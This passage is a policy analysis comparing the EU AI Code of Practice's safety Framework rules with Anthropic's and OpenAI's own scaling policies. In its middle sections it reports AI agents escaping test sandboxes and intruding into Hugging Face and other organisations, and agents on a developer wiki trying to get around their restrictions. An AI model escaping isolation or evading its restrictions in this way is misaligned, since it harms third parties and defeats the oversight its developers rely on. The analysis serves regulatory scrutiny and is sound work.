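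For the developer of a flagship model, the better reading of "necessary" is that some publication is required and the open question is how much. A company that wants to publish nothing could argue that the AI Office already has the full text and can assess the risks without the public's help. But every company could make that argument, and the Code expressly exempts a Signatory from publishing if all its models are similarly safe or safer than a safe reference model. That exemption would be pointless if publication were never necessary. The drafters also rely on outsiders elsewhere in the chapter, for instance when they suggest bug bounties, community-run evaluations and cooperation with independent researchers.

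The exemption will help few companies. It might cover a small developer whose only large model is no more dangerous than an open model that the developer can inspect in full, but it won't cover a company whose newest model outperforms all its earlier ones.

In a useful summary of the invented cyber tiers, the company would state that a model reaches tier 1 when it completes a simulated attack in half its attempts, and that the company then checks customers' identities and filters the model's answers. A researcher who knew the threshold could build a similar test, run the model on it and dispute the company's classification. The company could leave out how the filters work and which part of the simulated network is hardest to attack. It would probably also remove its estimate of when a model will reach tier 2, as commercially sensitive.

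The Code doesn't guarantee a summary of that quality. The published version of a Model Report must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and the safeguards, but Measure 10.2 doesn't list required contents for the published version of a Framework. A company could publish two pages stating that it defines tiers by capability and reviews them regularly, which would give readers nothing to test. The public can at least find out which models are classified as having systemic risk, because Article 52(6) obliges the Commission to publish a list of them and keep it current, subject to the protection of trade secrets.

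### The Framework assessment

Under Measure 1.3, companies must keep the information in their Framework up to date and the Framework itself at least state of the art. A Framework can fall behind the state of the art even if nothing at the company has changed, for example because a better method of testing for loss of control has become available elsewhere. Every update needs a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the text changed.

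Companies also have to assess the Framework periodically. They must do so every 12 months, counting from "their placing of the model on the market", or earlier if they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined, or will materially undermine, the Framework's adequacy or their adherence to it. The Code gives three examples of such grounds:

- The company is about to change how it develops models, and it can foresee that this will make the risks from at least one of them unacceptable.
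- A serious incident or a near miss involving its own or a similar model probably indicates that the risks from at least one of its models aren't acceptable.
- The risks from at least one model have changed materially or are likely to, for instance because safeguards have become less effective or the model has gained new capabilities.

The annual deadline is unclear for a company with several models. Suppose it releases one every three months. If each release starts its own 12-month count, the company has to assess the same Framework four times a year. If each release restarts a single count, the routine assessment never falls due. The sensible reading is that a single count starts with the first release under the Code and later releases don't affect it. On that reading, a Signatory that released a new model in August 2025 had to complete its first assessment by August 2026.

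An assessment covers adequacy and adherence. For adequacy, the company considers whether its processes and measures suit the risks from its models, given how it develops, sells and uses them now and expects to over the next 12 months. For adherence, it lists every instance since the last assessment in which it didn't follow its Framework and gives the reasons. It also lists any measures it needs to take to keep following the Framework. If these findings point to a risk of further lapses, it must include a remediation plan.

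Suppose Larch, the invented company's model, goes on sale on 20 April 2027, and the company carries out its first routine assessment a year later. The adherence part records that engineers skipped one test during training because a server had failed, and that identity checks for the advanced cyber functions, which the Framework required before release, started nine days after it. The skipped test could reasonably wait for the annual assessment, but the missing identity checks probably couldn't, because for nine days Larch was on sale without a safeguard the company had relied on to judge the risk acceptable. The company should have begun an assessment when it discovered that lapse. Its remediation plan is to make the training software stop at each trigger point until somebody records a result, and to check every tier 1 safeguard before any release.

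The adequacy part is harder for the company. An upgraded Larch has already beaten the defended network in 4 of 30 attempts, and the company expects its next model to reach tier 2 within the year. Tier 2 requires the company to protect the weights against state attackers, and that protection takes 12 months to build. Tier 2 is the last tier in the Framework, so the company needs to add a third. The changelog for the new version could read: "Version 1.1, 9 May 2028. Adds a third cyber tier because we expect a model to reach tier 2 within 12 months. Training now stops at each trigger point until staff record the test, because they missed one in 2027." The company would have to give the AI Office this version by 16 May.

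Measure 1.4 covers the Framework and its updates, but no provision expressly requires a company to send the AI Office the assessment behind an update. Unless the AI Office asks for the assessment, it sees only what the company puts in the changelog. An assessment that finds nothing to change would produce no update, and the company might never share it.

The company also assesses itself, and Measure 1.3 doesn't require an outside reviewer. A company that follows the Code's model allocation of responsibilities will have an internal audit function that can check the work. At small companies, the board might approve the assessment. Because no outside review is required, staff are an important source of information about lapses. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* describes an AI Office channel through which people who work with providers of general-purpose models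 can report problems anonymously and answer follow-up questions. Companies that build products on a model can also file complaints, but not anonymously.

### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test of the triggers

*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) states that the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face began when OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test of their hacking abilities. OpenAI disclosed the intrusion to the public and to the AI Office.

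The obvious ground for an early Framework assessment is the one about serious incidents and near misses. Herbosch considers the incident reportable under the Act, and therefore serious in the legal sense. That could be disputed, because the law is somewhat unclear about how serious an incident must be. The dispute hardly matters for the assessment, because the Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't, and an intrusion into another company's systems is at least a near miss.

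The rest of the ground, that the incident is "likely to indicate" that the risks from at least one of the company's models aren't acceptable, is more open to argument. OpenAI could argue that how a model behaves when instructed to hack in a test reveals little about a product that refuses such requests and whose users OpenAI monitors. That argument is fair for misuse by customers but much weaker for loss of control, because the models acted outside the limits OpenAI had set. The Code also lists isolating models in sandboxes as a security measure, and here the isolation failed.

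Lawyers could also argue about whether the models count at all. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the cases raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers contest the Act's reach. The Code's definitions of "model" and "similar model" both build on the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research and development before release. On a strict reading, an incident with a purely internal model therefore falls outside the example.

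That reading probably doesn't free OpenAI from an assessment, since the three grounds are only examples. An assessment is required whenever the company has reason to doubt that its Framework is adequate or that it has followed it. The Framework has to take into account the models OpenAI is developing as well as those it sells. If the Framework provides for isolated tests, the escape raises the question of whether staff followed it. If it doesn't cover isolation, it looks inadequate. Either way, OpenAI would struggle to justify skipping the assessment.

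Other Signatories also have to consider the incident, because the ground includes incidents involving similar models. Anthropic has a more direct reason to do so. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error left supposedly isolated environments connected to the internet. A company with comparable models and no such incident has a weaker reason, but it should at least check whether its tests depend on the same kind of isolation.

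ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026) describes how agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used DseWiki, a German site for developers, as a noticeboard between May and July. Outside researchers attributed 14,666 edits to 3,103 agents, some of which tried to get around their own restrictions or exploit flaws in the site. Together with the intrusion into Hugging Face, this episode suggests that OpenAI's controls on agents under test or in training were generally inadequate.

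The Code sets precise deadlines for reporting such incidents but none for the assessment that may follow. Under Measure 9.3, the time allowed for an initial report depends on the harm and runs from the day the company becomes aware of its model's involvement:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
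| A serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of Union rules that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting period starts once a company reasonably suspects that its model caused the harm. A company that learned on 1 June that its agents had carried out a serious breach would have to send an initial report by 6 June. It must then send an intermediate report at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

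An informal briefing may not satisfy the reporting requirement. At the end of July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about the incidents before they became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. On the separate RubyGems incident, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* quotes a Commission spokesperson confirming that the AI Office knew about it and was in touch with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal report.

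The reports would give OpenAI much of the material for an assessment, because the final one must analyze the root cause and any safeguards that failed or that the model circumvented. A company that can explain this to the AI Office can also say whether its Framework needs to change, so a long delay between the final report and the assessment would be hard to excuse. The intrusion happened a few weeks before the lenient first year ended, but a company that still hadn't assessed its Framework that autumn would be in breach under full enforcement. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules. If the rewrite also changes the Framework, OpenAI should send the AI Office the new version with a changelog.

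No company appears to have published a Framework assessment, either routine or after an incident. The Code doesn't require publication, and Measure 10.2 covers only summaries of Frameworks, Model Reports and their updates. OpenAI has published an account of the July intrusion, and METR has published an investigation. A Framework assessment would also have to cover every lapse since the previous assessment and the company's plans for the next 12 months.

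## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy compared with the Code

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy almost two years before the Code and has since rewritten it so heavily that a comparison needs two versions. Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025 and was in force when the Commission published the Code. Version 3.4 (Anthropic, 2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and seems to be the latest, since *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) still linked to it as the current policy on 12 November.

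### Version 2.2: thresholds and required safeguards

In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic matched capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model becomes much more dangerous, with sets of safeguards. One threshold was the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use a CBRN weapon, and another was the ability to substantially strengthen a moderately resourced state's CBRN weapons programme. Two more thresholds covered AI research. A model would reach one if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the other if it could dramatically speed up the combined growth of training compute and algorithmic efficiency.

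Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3, which the lower CBRN threshold required, combines filters and access controls against misuse with stronger protection of the weights. Anthropic could deploy or store a model only if its capabilities were far enough below the thresholds for ASL-2 to suffice, or if ASL-3 was in place and a further assessment had confirmed that the model did not need stronger safeguards. Anthropic also had to make a positive case that a new model was far from a threshold, so an inconclusive test was a reason for stronger safeguards. The Code's safety margin works similarly.

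On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not reach the entry-level research threshold, but conceded that it was becoming harder to rule this out confidently and that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy replaced the threshold.

### Version 3: company plans and industry recommendations

Since version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic has listed two kinds of mitigation for each threshold: those it plans to carry out whatever its rivals do, and those it thinks the whole industry should adopt. It doesn't promise to adopt the industry-wide mitigations if its rivals don't.

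| Threshold in version 3.4 | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon: the model significantly helps people with basic technical training | Maintain or improve ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons: the model replaces scarce, world-leading specialists | Extend protections of at least ASL-3 strength to more uses; share the most worrying threats with policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, with security roughly at RAND's level 4, meant to stop most operations by leading state hackers |
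| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings: the model has enough access and autonomy that catastrophic sabotage is plausible | Describe the model's abilities and tendencies, the monitoring and the risk in Risk Reports | A strong argument that the model won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research: AI replaces all of Anthropic's researchers or doubles the pace of AI progress | Ambitious security research; logs of all critical AI development; systematic alignment tests | A strong argument that neither state-backed users nor insiders, the chief executive included, could use the model to cause a catastrophe |

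Anthropic defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one year. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold in a year under a doubling. AI must plausibly be responsible for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap contains dated goals for improving safeguards. Anthropic describes them as public goals against which it will grade itself, rather than "hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it set this goal in February 2026 for 1 January 2027 and reached it on 6 October. That month Anthropic also added a plan to produce a framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes'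 *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report assesses the risk left after Anthropic's mitigations and explains whether the benefits of its models justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, approve the report and decide what to do in response. They then share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors. They also propose changes to the policy, and the board approves the changes after consulting the Trust.

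### The two versions against Measure 1.1

If either version had been Anthropic's Framework, it would have met some of Measure 1.1 and missed some of it.

| Item in Measure 1.1 | Version 2.2 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger points | Present: a full assessment at four times the effective compute or after six months of post-training improvements | Missing: Anthropic fixes when it publishes reports, not when it tests |
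| Tiers for CBRN | Present | Partial: chemical and biological weapons only |
| Tiers for loss of control | Partial: automation of AI research | Mostly present, but the misalignment tier is hard to measure |
| Tiers for cyber offence | Missing | Missing |
| Tiers for harmful manipulation | Missing | Missing |
| Mitigations per tier | Present for ASL-3, incomplete above it | Partial: firm for weapons, looser for misalignment |
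| Timeline estimates | Partial: informal estimates of what further scaling would do | Missing |
| Outside influence on decisions | Partial: expert input on assessments | Partial: external review, and the Trust's approval in one case |
| Allocation of responsibility | Partial | Partial |
| Update process | Present | Present |

Trigger points were a strength of the older version. Anthropic originally tested every three months, found that this left its teams too little time to improve their methods, and changed the interval to six. Point 1 requires this kind of reasoning. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to analyse a new model's risks when it releases one that is significantly more capable, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Neither requirement covers testing during training. Anthropic's *Risk Report*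 (2026) for August has a section on its review before internal deployment, but the policy no longer sets a schedule for these internal checks.

**Cyber offence.** Version 2.2 listed cyber operations as a capability to investigate that might later need stronger safeguards, but it set no threshold that would trigger them. Version 3.4 omits that entry. The ambitious security projects in its last row protect Anthropic from hackers but do nothing to stop customers from using Claude to hack others. The omission is odd for a company whose own models broke into three organisations during tests. Anthropic's published safety assessments of its models do cover cyber capabilities, and the policy refers readers to the Usage Policy for risks outside its scope, but neither version includes the cyber tier that the Code requires.

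**Harmful manipulation.** Anthropic left persuasion out of version 2.2 because it thought researchers didn't yet understand the capability well enough to make commitments about it. That was fair for a voluntary policy, but the Code doesn't allow it for a specified risk. Version 3.4 covers manipulation only as a form of sabotage, in which a misaligned model might deceive its users or tamper with the evidence about its own safety. None of the thresholds in the table covers a political campaign that uses an obedient Claude to mislead voters.

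The automated-research threshold raises a different problem under the Code, because once a model reaches it, version 3.4 has no higher tier for automated research. Zinner reports that on 10 November 2026, in a filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Both statements can be true because the threshold can depend on the pace of progress across several models.

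A safety margin would also change how this threshold is applied. In its August report, Anthropic put the acceleration below the threshold of a factor of two. METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated that the report's figures implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't. Under a policy without a margin, it is reasonable to settle on that conclusion. Under Measure 4.1, an estimate only 1.5% below the threshold, with large uncertainty around it, would hardly count as below it.

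Anthropic evidently makes forecasts, because METR lists forecasts for future models among the material Anthropic redacted. The public filing doesn't name the future models or give the date or the size of the expected acceleration. Point 2(c) entitles the AI Office to more information than investors received.

Version 3.4 does better on outside influence than on forecasts, although it lacks the statement that point 2(d) requires. Anthropic must commission an external review when a Risk Report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information, but the reviewers can only comment. The Trust, by contrast, must approve a Risk Report if Anthropic relies heavily on a comparison with rivals' models to justify going ahead. It is debatable whether the Trust is an "external actor", since its role is part of Anthropic's governance, but a cautious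 drafter would describe that role.

Anthropic's policy assigns responsibility more clearly than the Code requires in one respect, because it names the two people who make the final decision. However, it separates roles less than the Code's model allocation does. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions, oversees how staff carry out the policy, interprets it and receives reports of breaches. The model allocation would divide that work among at least two people. Version 3.4 of the policy also does not prevent the officer from running research, a combination that the model allocation rules out for the executive who monitors risk. There is some protection, because staff can report breaches to another executive, and a board member must be available if the report concerns the officer.

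Anthropic goes further than Measure 1.3 in checking its own conduct. About once a year, it commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review covers only adherence, so it wouldn't replace the part of a Framework assessment that covers adequacy. In October 2024, Anthropic also publicly admitted four lapses, including a round of evaluations that finished three days late and some tests that lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. One remedy for the late round was to allow more time between evaluations. That change is legitimate, but a regulator would want to see it explained in a changelog.

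### The dropped pledge

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic describes this as a commitment to reduce the risk from its models to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. That slightly overstates the old promise, because version 2.2 already had a marginal-risk clause as an exception to the general rule that Anthropic would stop if safeguards were inadequate.

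Anthropic's main reason for the change is a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company also blames slow government action, and that its hope that policies like its own would become industry standards or feed into law was only partly met. Anthropic also found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, so it now prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue.

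The remaining pledge depends on competitors. Anthropic will delay development and deployment as necessary if it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and it can't yet match them. Anthropic added in version 3.1 that it remains free to pause in any other circumstances.

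In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule, but he thinks the company broke promises people had relied on, making future trust harder between companies and with governments. In a second post, he calls the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". He also relays Peter Wildeford's view that if Anthropic doesn't follow its own industry recommendations even while it leads, its experiment in voluntary self-governance has largely failed.

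*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from GovAI, is less critical. It argues that honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't keep, and it welcomes the transparency of the Roadmap and Risk Reports, although these still rely largely on self-reporting. It warns that other companies could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

Anthropic's argument is fairly strong where there are no binding rules, but weaker in the European market. In version 3.4, Anthropic writes that the best way to carry out its recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers, and the AI Act goes some way towards that. A company that holds back an unsafe model in the EU is obeying a rule that also applies to its rivals, including those that haven't signed the Code. The argument still has some force because enforcement is new and a rival could keep developing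 its models for other markets.

### Whether Anthropic can honour both texts

On paper, Anthropic can comply with both its Responsible Scaling Policy and the Code. Version 3.4 of the policy never obliges the company to release a model or continue training, so stopping because the Code's Measure 4.2 requires acceptable risks would not break the policy. The policy has become a weaker constraint than the Code, so an employee who follows only the policy could breach the Code.

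The policy and the Code lead to different results when a competitor is close behind, which is the case Anthropic rewrote its policy to prepare for. Suppose that in March Anthropic has a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, its safeguards don't contain the risk, and no rival is close. Both the policy and the Code require it to wait. By June a competitor is about to finish a comparable model. Anthropic no longer has a significant lead, so its policy lets it proceed. But its model and safeguards haven't changed, so if the risk was unacceptable under the Framework in March, it still is in June. Anthropic could lawfully proceed only if its Framework contained a marginal-risk clause and the AI Office accepted the situation as exceptional.

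Anthropic promises to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. Such an admission would be evidence against a Model Report that called the same risk acceptable. Anthropic's test is also different, because it considers whether a model's benefits justify its risks, while Measure 4.1 of the Code relies on risk tiers and a safety margin. A company could honestly conclude that the benefits justify the risks and still fail the Code's test.

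Anthropic could avoid the conflict by keeping such a model off the EU market. But the conflict might remain if its staff in the EU used the model, because it is unresolved whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market.

So far, Anthropic has been more cautious than its policy requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but thinks the field has to slow down, and adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. On 30 November he announced that the company had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and would extend the delay if its safety and security progress was unsatisfactory. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic used the delay to move more than 100 additional employees to safety work, Mathur reports in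 *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days.

It is unclear whether the policy required any of this. The competitor commitments apply once Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and Anthropic has declared the threshold met based on models it expects to build. But Anthropic must also have clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, which is hard to establish. Amodei describes the steps as voluntary. Under the Code, the reason for the delay matters less than how it ends. Anthropic's satisfaction with its progress won't be enough to end the delay in January unless the risks of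 continuing are also acceptable under its Framework.

### Which document went to the AI Office

Anthropic's documents indicate that its Framework is probably not the Responsible Scaling Policy. In version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic writes that the policy may serve some regulatory requirements but isn't meant to be comprehensive, and that it will address requirements that exceed or differ from the policy "through separate documents". One such document is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published on 19 December 2025 to comply with California's SB 53. On its voluntary commitments page, Anthropic describes this as its compliance framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and the Responsible Scaling Policy as its voluntary safety policy.

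The EU's rules are an obvious candidate for those other requirements, but Anthropic doesn't appear to have named the document it gave the AI Office. In July 2025 it announced that it intended to sign the Code, and trade press such as PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance* expected the new Frameworks to build on existing company policies. The simplest explanation is that Anthropic submitted its California document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. But it released several new models between August and December 2025, so its EU Framework was due before it published the California one. It may have submitted an earlier or longer version, written a third document for the EU, or relied on the AI Office's leniency in the first year.

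The Frontier Compliance Framework would fill one gap in the Responsible Scaling Policy but probably leave another. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) lists cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats and loss of control among the risks the framework covers. Harmful manipulation isn't on that list, and Anthropic had no reason to add it under California's SB 53, because that law's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include persuasion. If Anthropic sent the AI Office only this framework, it would still need to add a risk tier for manipulation.

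Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy positions, calls the California text a weaker alternative to the Responsible Scaling Policy with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by Mowshowitz, reproduces his list of complaints. If Calvin is right, the text would be a poor Framework, since Measure 4.2 covers the use of models inside the company as well as their release. The AI Office holds an unredacted version, which may be better than the public one.

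## OpenAI's Preparedness Framework compared with the Code

OpenAI also keeps its voluntary policy separate from the document it wrote for regulators, but unlike Anthropic it has published a summary of the regulatory document. The voluntary policy began in December 2023 with the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which rated models on several risks and set up a Safety Advisory Group. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025 and was in force when the Commission published the Code. It still appears to be the latest version, since OpenAI used it to assess its newest models in September 2026. The newer text to compare with the Code is therefore the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, the public summary of OpenAI's EU Framework.

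### What OpenAI tracks

The Preparedness Framework covers only risks of "severe harm", which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability closely if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable and severe, was not possible with the tools of 2021, and would cause immediate or irreparable harm. Three capabilities meet these criteria, and each has two thresholds.

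| Tracked Category | High | Critical | Safeguards at High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole production cycle without human help | Strong security; protection against misuse before release |
| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out novel attacks from a general goal | As above, plus protection against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
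| AI self-improvement | Equals a strong mid-career research engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research | Strong security |

If a model reaches Critical in any of the three categories, OpenAI halts further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough.

OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, and it treats any single result as a lower bound on what the model can do. This is close to the Code's safety margin. The fixed comparison with 2021 also improves on Microsoft's and Amazon's approach, because a rival's release can't move an OpenAI model back below a biological threshold. But when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it always considers which dangerous models other developers have released and how well those developers protect them. This comparison is routine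 and separate from the clause on competitors' releases, whereas the AI Office wants such comparisons only in exceptional circumstances.

### Who decides

The Safety Advisory Group consists of OpenAI leaders from several departments. It first receives a Capabilities Report with the results of automated tests. It then either decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or asks for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or expert attempts to misuse the model. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group reviews a Safeguards Report, which covers each way the harm could happen, the protection against it and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend release, more testing or stronger safeguards.

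The group only advises, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can make it without the group. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision.

Two of the Code's four responsibilities clearly appear in the Preparedness Framework, where the chief executive owns the risk and the board committee oversees it. The Safety Advisory Group best fits the support and monitoring role, but nothing in the framework prevents its chair from also running research. For assurance, OpenAI mentions outside audits of its security but no internal audit of its risk decisions.

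OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework names the company's Irish subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, as the legal provider of its models in the EU, and gives the subsidiary's board oversight of systemic risk "for EU purposes". For the details of release decisions, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which gives OpenAI's main board the power to reverse a decision. The Irish directors may have such a power under company law, but the summary doesn't mention one. If they can't stop a release in the EU, their oversight would hardly have the practical effect that the European Commission looks for in its analysis of Measure 8.1.

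The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The head of Preparedness is among the people who can propose changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, so the framework would need updating if the team has been disbanded.

### The two texts against Measure 1.1

For the Frontier Governance Framework, "missing" means missing from the public summary, and the full text may contain more.

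| Item in Measure 1.1 | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger points | Partial: tests before release; a checkpoint during development if forecasts justify it | Partial: two examples, without reasons |
| Tiers for CBRN | Partial: biological and chemical only | Partial: biological and chemical only |
| Tiers for cyber offence | Present | Present, but a model has reached the highest |
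| Tiers for loss of control | Partial: AI self-improvement only | Present, but mostly "exploratory" |
| Tiers for harmful manipulation | Missing | Missing |
| Mitigations per tier | Present at High, open at Critical | Missing: general measures only |
| Timeline estimates | Missing | Missing |
| Outside influence on decisions | Partial: optional expert opinions | Partial: optional input from experts and "other stakeholders" |
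| Allocation of responsibility | Partial | Partial |
| Update process | Present | Present |

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had a clear trigger point, calling for an evaluation at least every time effective training compute doubled. Version 2 has no fixed interval. The Frontier Governance Framework gives two examples of trigger points, the release of an updated model and a reason to believe that a model's risk has materially changed. The second is nearly circular, since lighter evaluations are meant to give the company such a reason.

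The most pressing gap is in the tiers for cyber offence. The third and highest cyber tier in the Frontier Governance Framework has the same definition as the Preparedness Framework's Critical threshold, which GPT-6 Astra reached in September 2026. Measure 4.1 of the Code requires at least one tier that no model has reached, so OpenAI needs a fourth. No public version seems to have one.

The summary has a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework. It covers any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The Preparedness Framework's bar is at least 40 times higher for deaths and 200 times higher for damage, if "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least 200 billion. Yet the summary's upper two tiers for cyber and CBRN largely reproduce the High and Critical thresholds, which OpenAI chose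 with the higher bar in mind. A model could perhaps help to kill 60 people with a simple chemical weapon and still be in tier 1. OpenAI may have good reasons for leaving the tiers where they were, but point 2(a) requires it to give them.

The voluntary text, Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, is stronger on mitigations than the legal one, the Frontier Governance Framework. Version 2 links each threshold to particular safeguards, while the Frontier Governance Framework describes monitoring, investigations and security controls in general terms and does not assign any of them to a tier.

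OpenAI clearly makes forecasts, because version 2 has rules for models that it has "forecasted to reach Critical capability", but neither text contains a timeline estimate. OpenAI's first Critical cyber model came seven months after its first High one, so a published estimate in early 2026 would have helped others prepare for it.

In the summary, OpenAI says it may include feedback from the US government and the European Commission, among others, when identifying risks. It doesn't say whether a government can influence a decision to release a model, which is the subject of point 2(d).

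**Updates.** OpenAI goes beyond Measure 1.3 by promising to publish the changelog within 30 days of a material update. It also promises to assess the Framework at least every 12 months, but starts counting from the dates the Code and the California law took effect. Under the Code, the 12 months start from a model's release.

### Persuasion

OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion less than three months before the Code made harmful manipulation one of the four specified risks. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation as a critical risk. OpenAI said that the risk didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that much of the problem needed solutions from society, such as standards for tracing the origin of AI-generated content. According to its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI instead addresses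 persuasion through the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave; restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying with its products; and investigations of misuse.

The decision was defensible by OpenAI's own criteria, because a disinformation campaign rarely kills thousands of people and its effects are usually slow and hard to trace. But the AI Act's definition of systemic risk also includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, so a manipulated election can count even if nobody dies. A Signatory can't use its own severity threshold to remove a risk from the Code's list.

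The Frontier Governance Framework again includes harmful manipulation, with influence operations and election interference as examples, but it has no tiers for this risk. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and believes that monitoring after release may work better than evaluations before it. Measure 3.4 requires an estimate of probability and severity for each risk, but OpenAI has so far made estimates only for the other three.

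OpenAI's argument has some merit. The damage a persuasive model does depends on who uses it, on how many people and through which platforms, and a laboratory test captures little of that. Large campaigns also leave traces that a company can look for, such as hundreds of accounts producing the same messages. However, monitoring finds a campaign only after it has begun, so a company can't use it to decide whether to release the model. It also works poorly once somebody has copied the text to another platform. The Code requires both monitoring and tiers, so a company can't substitute one for the other.

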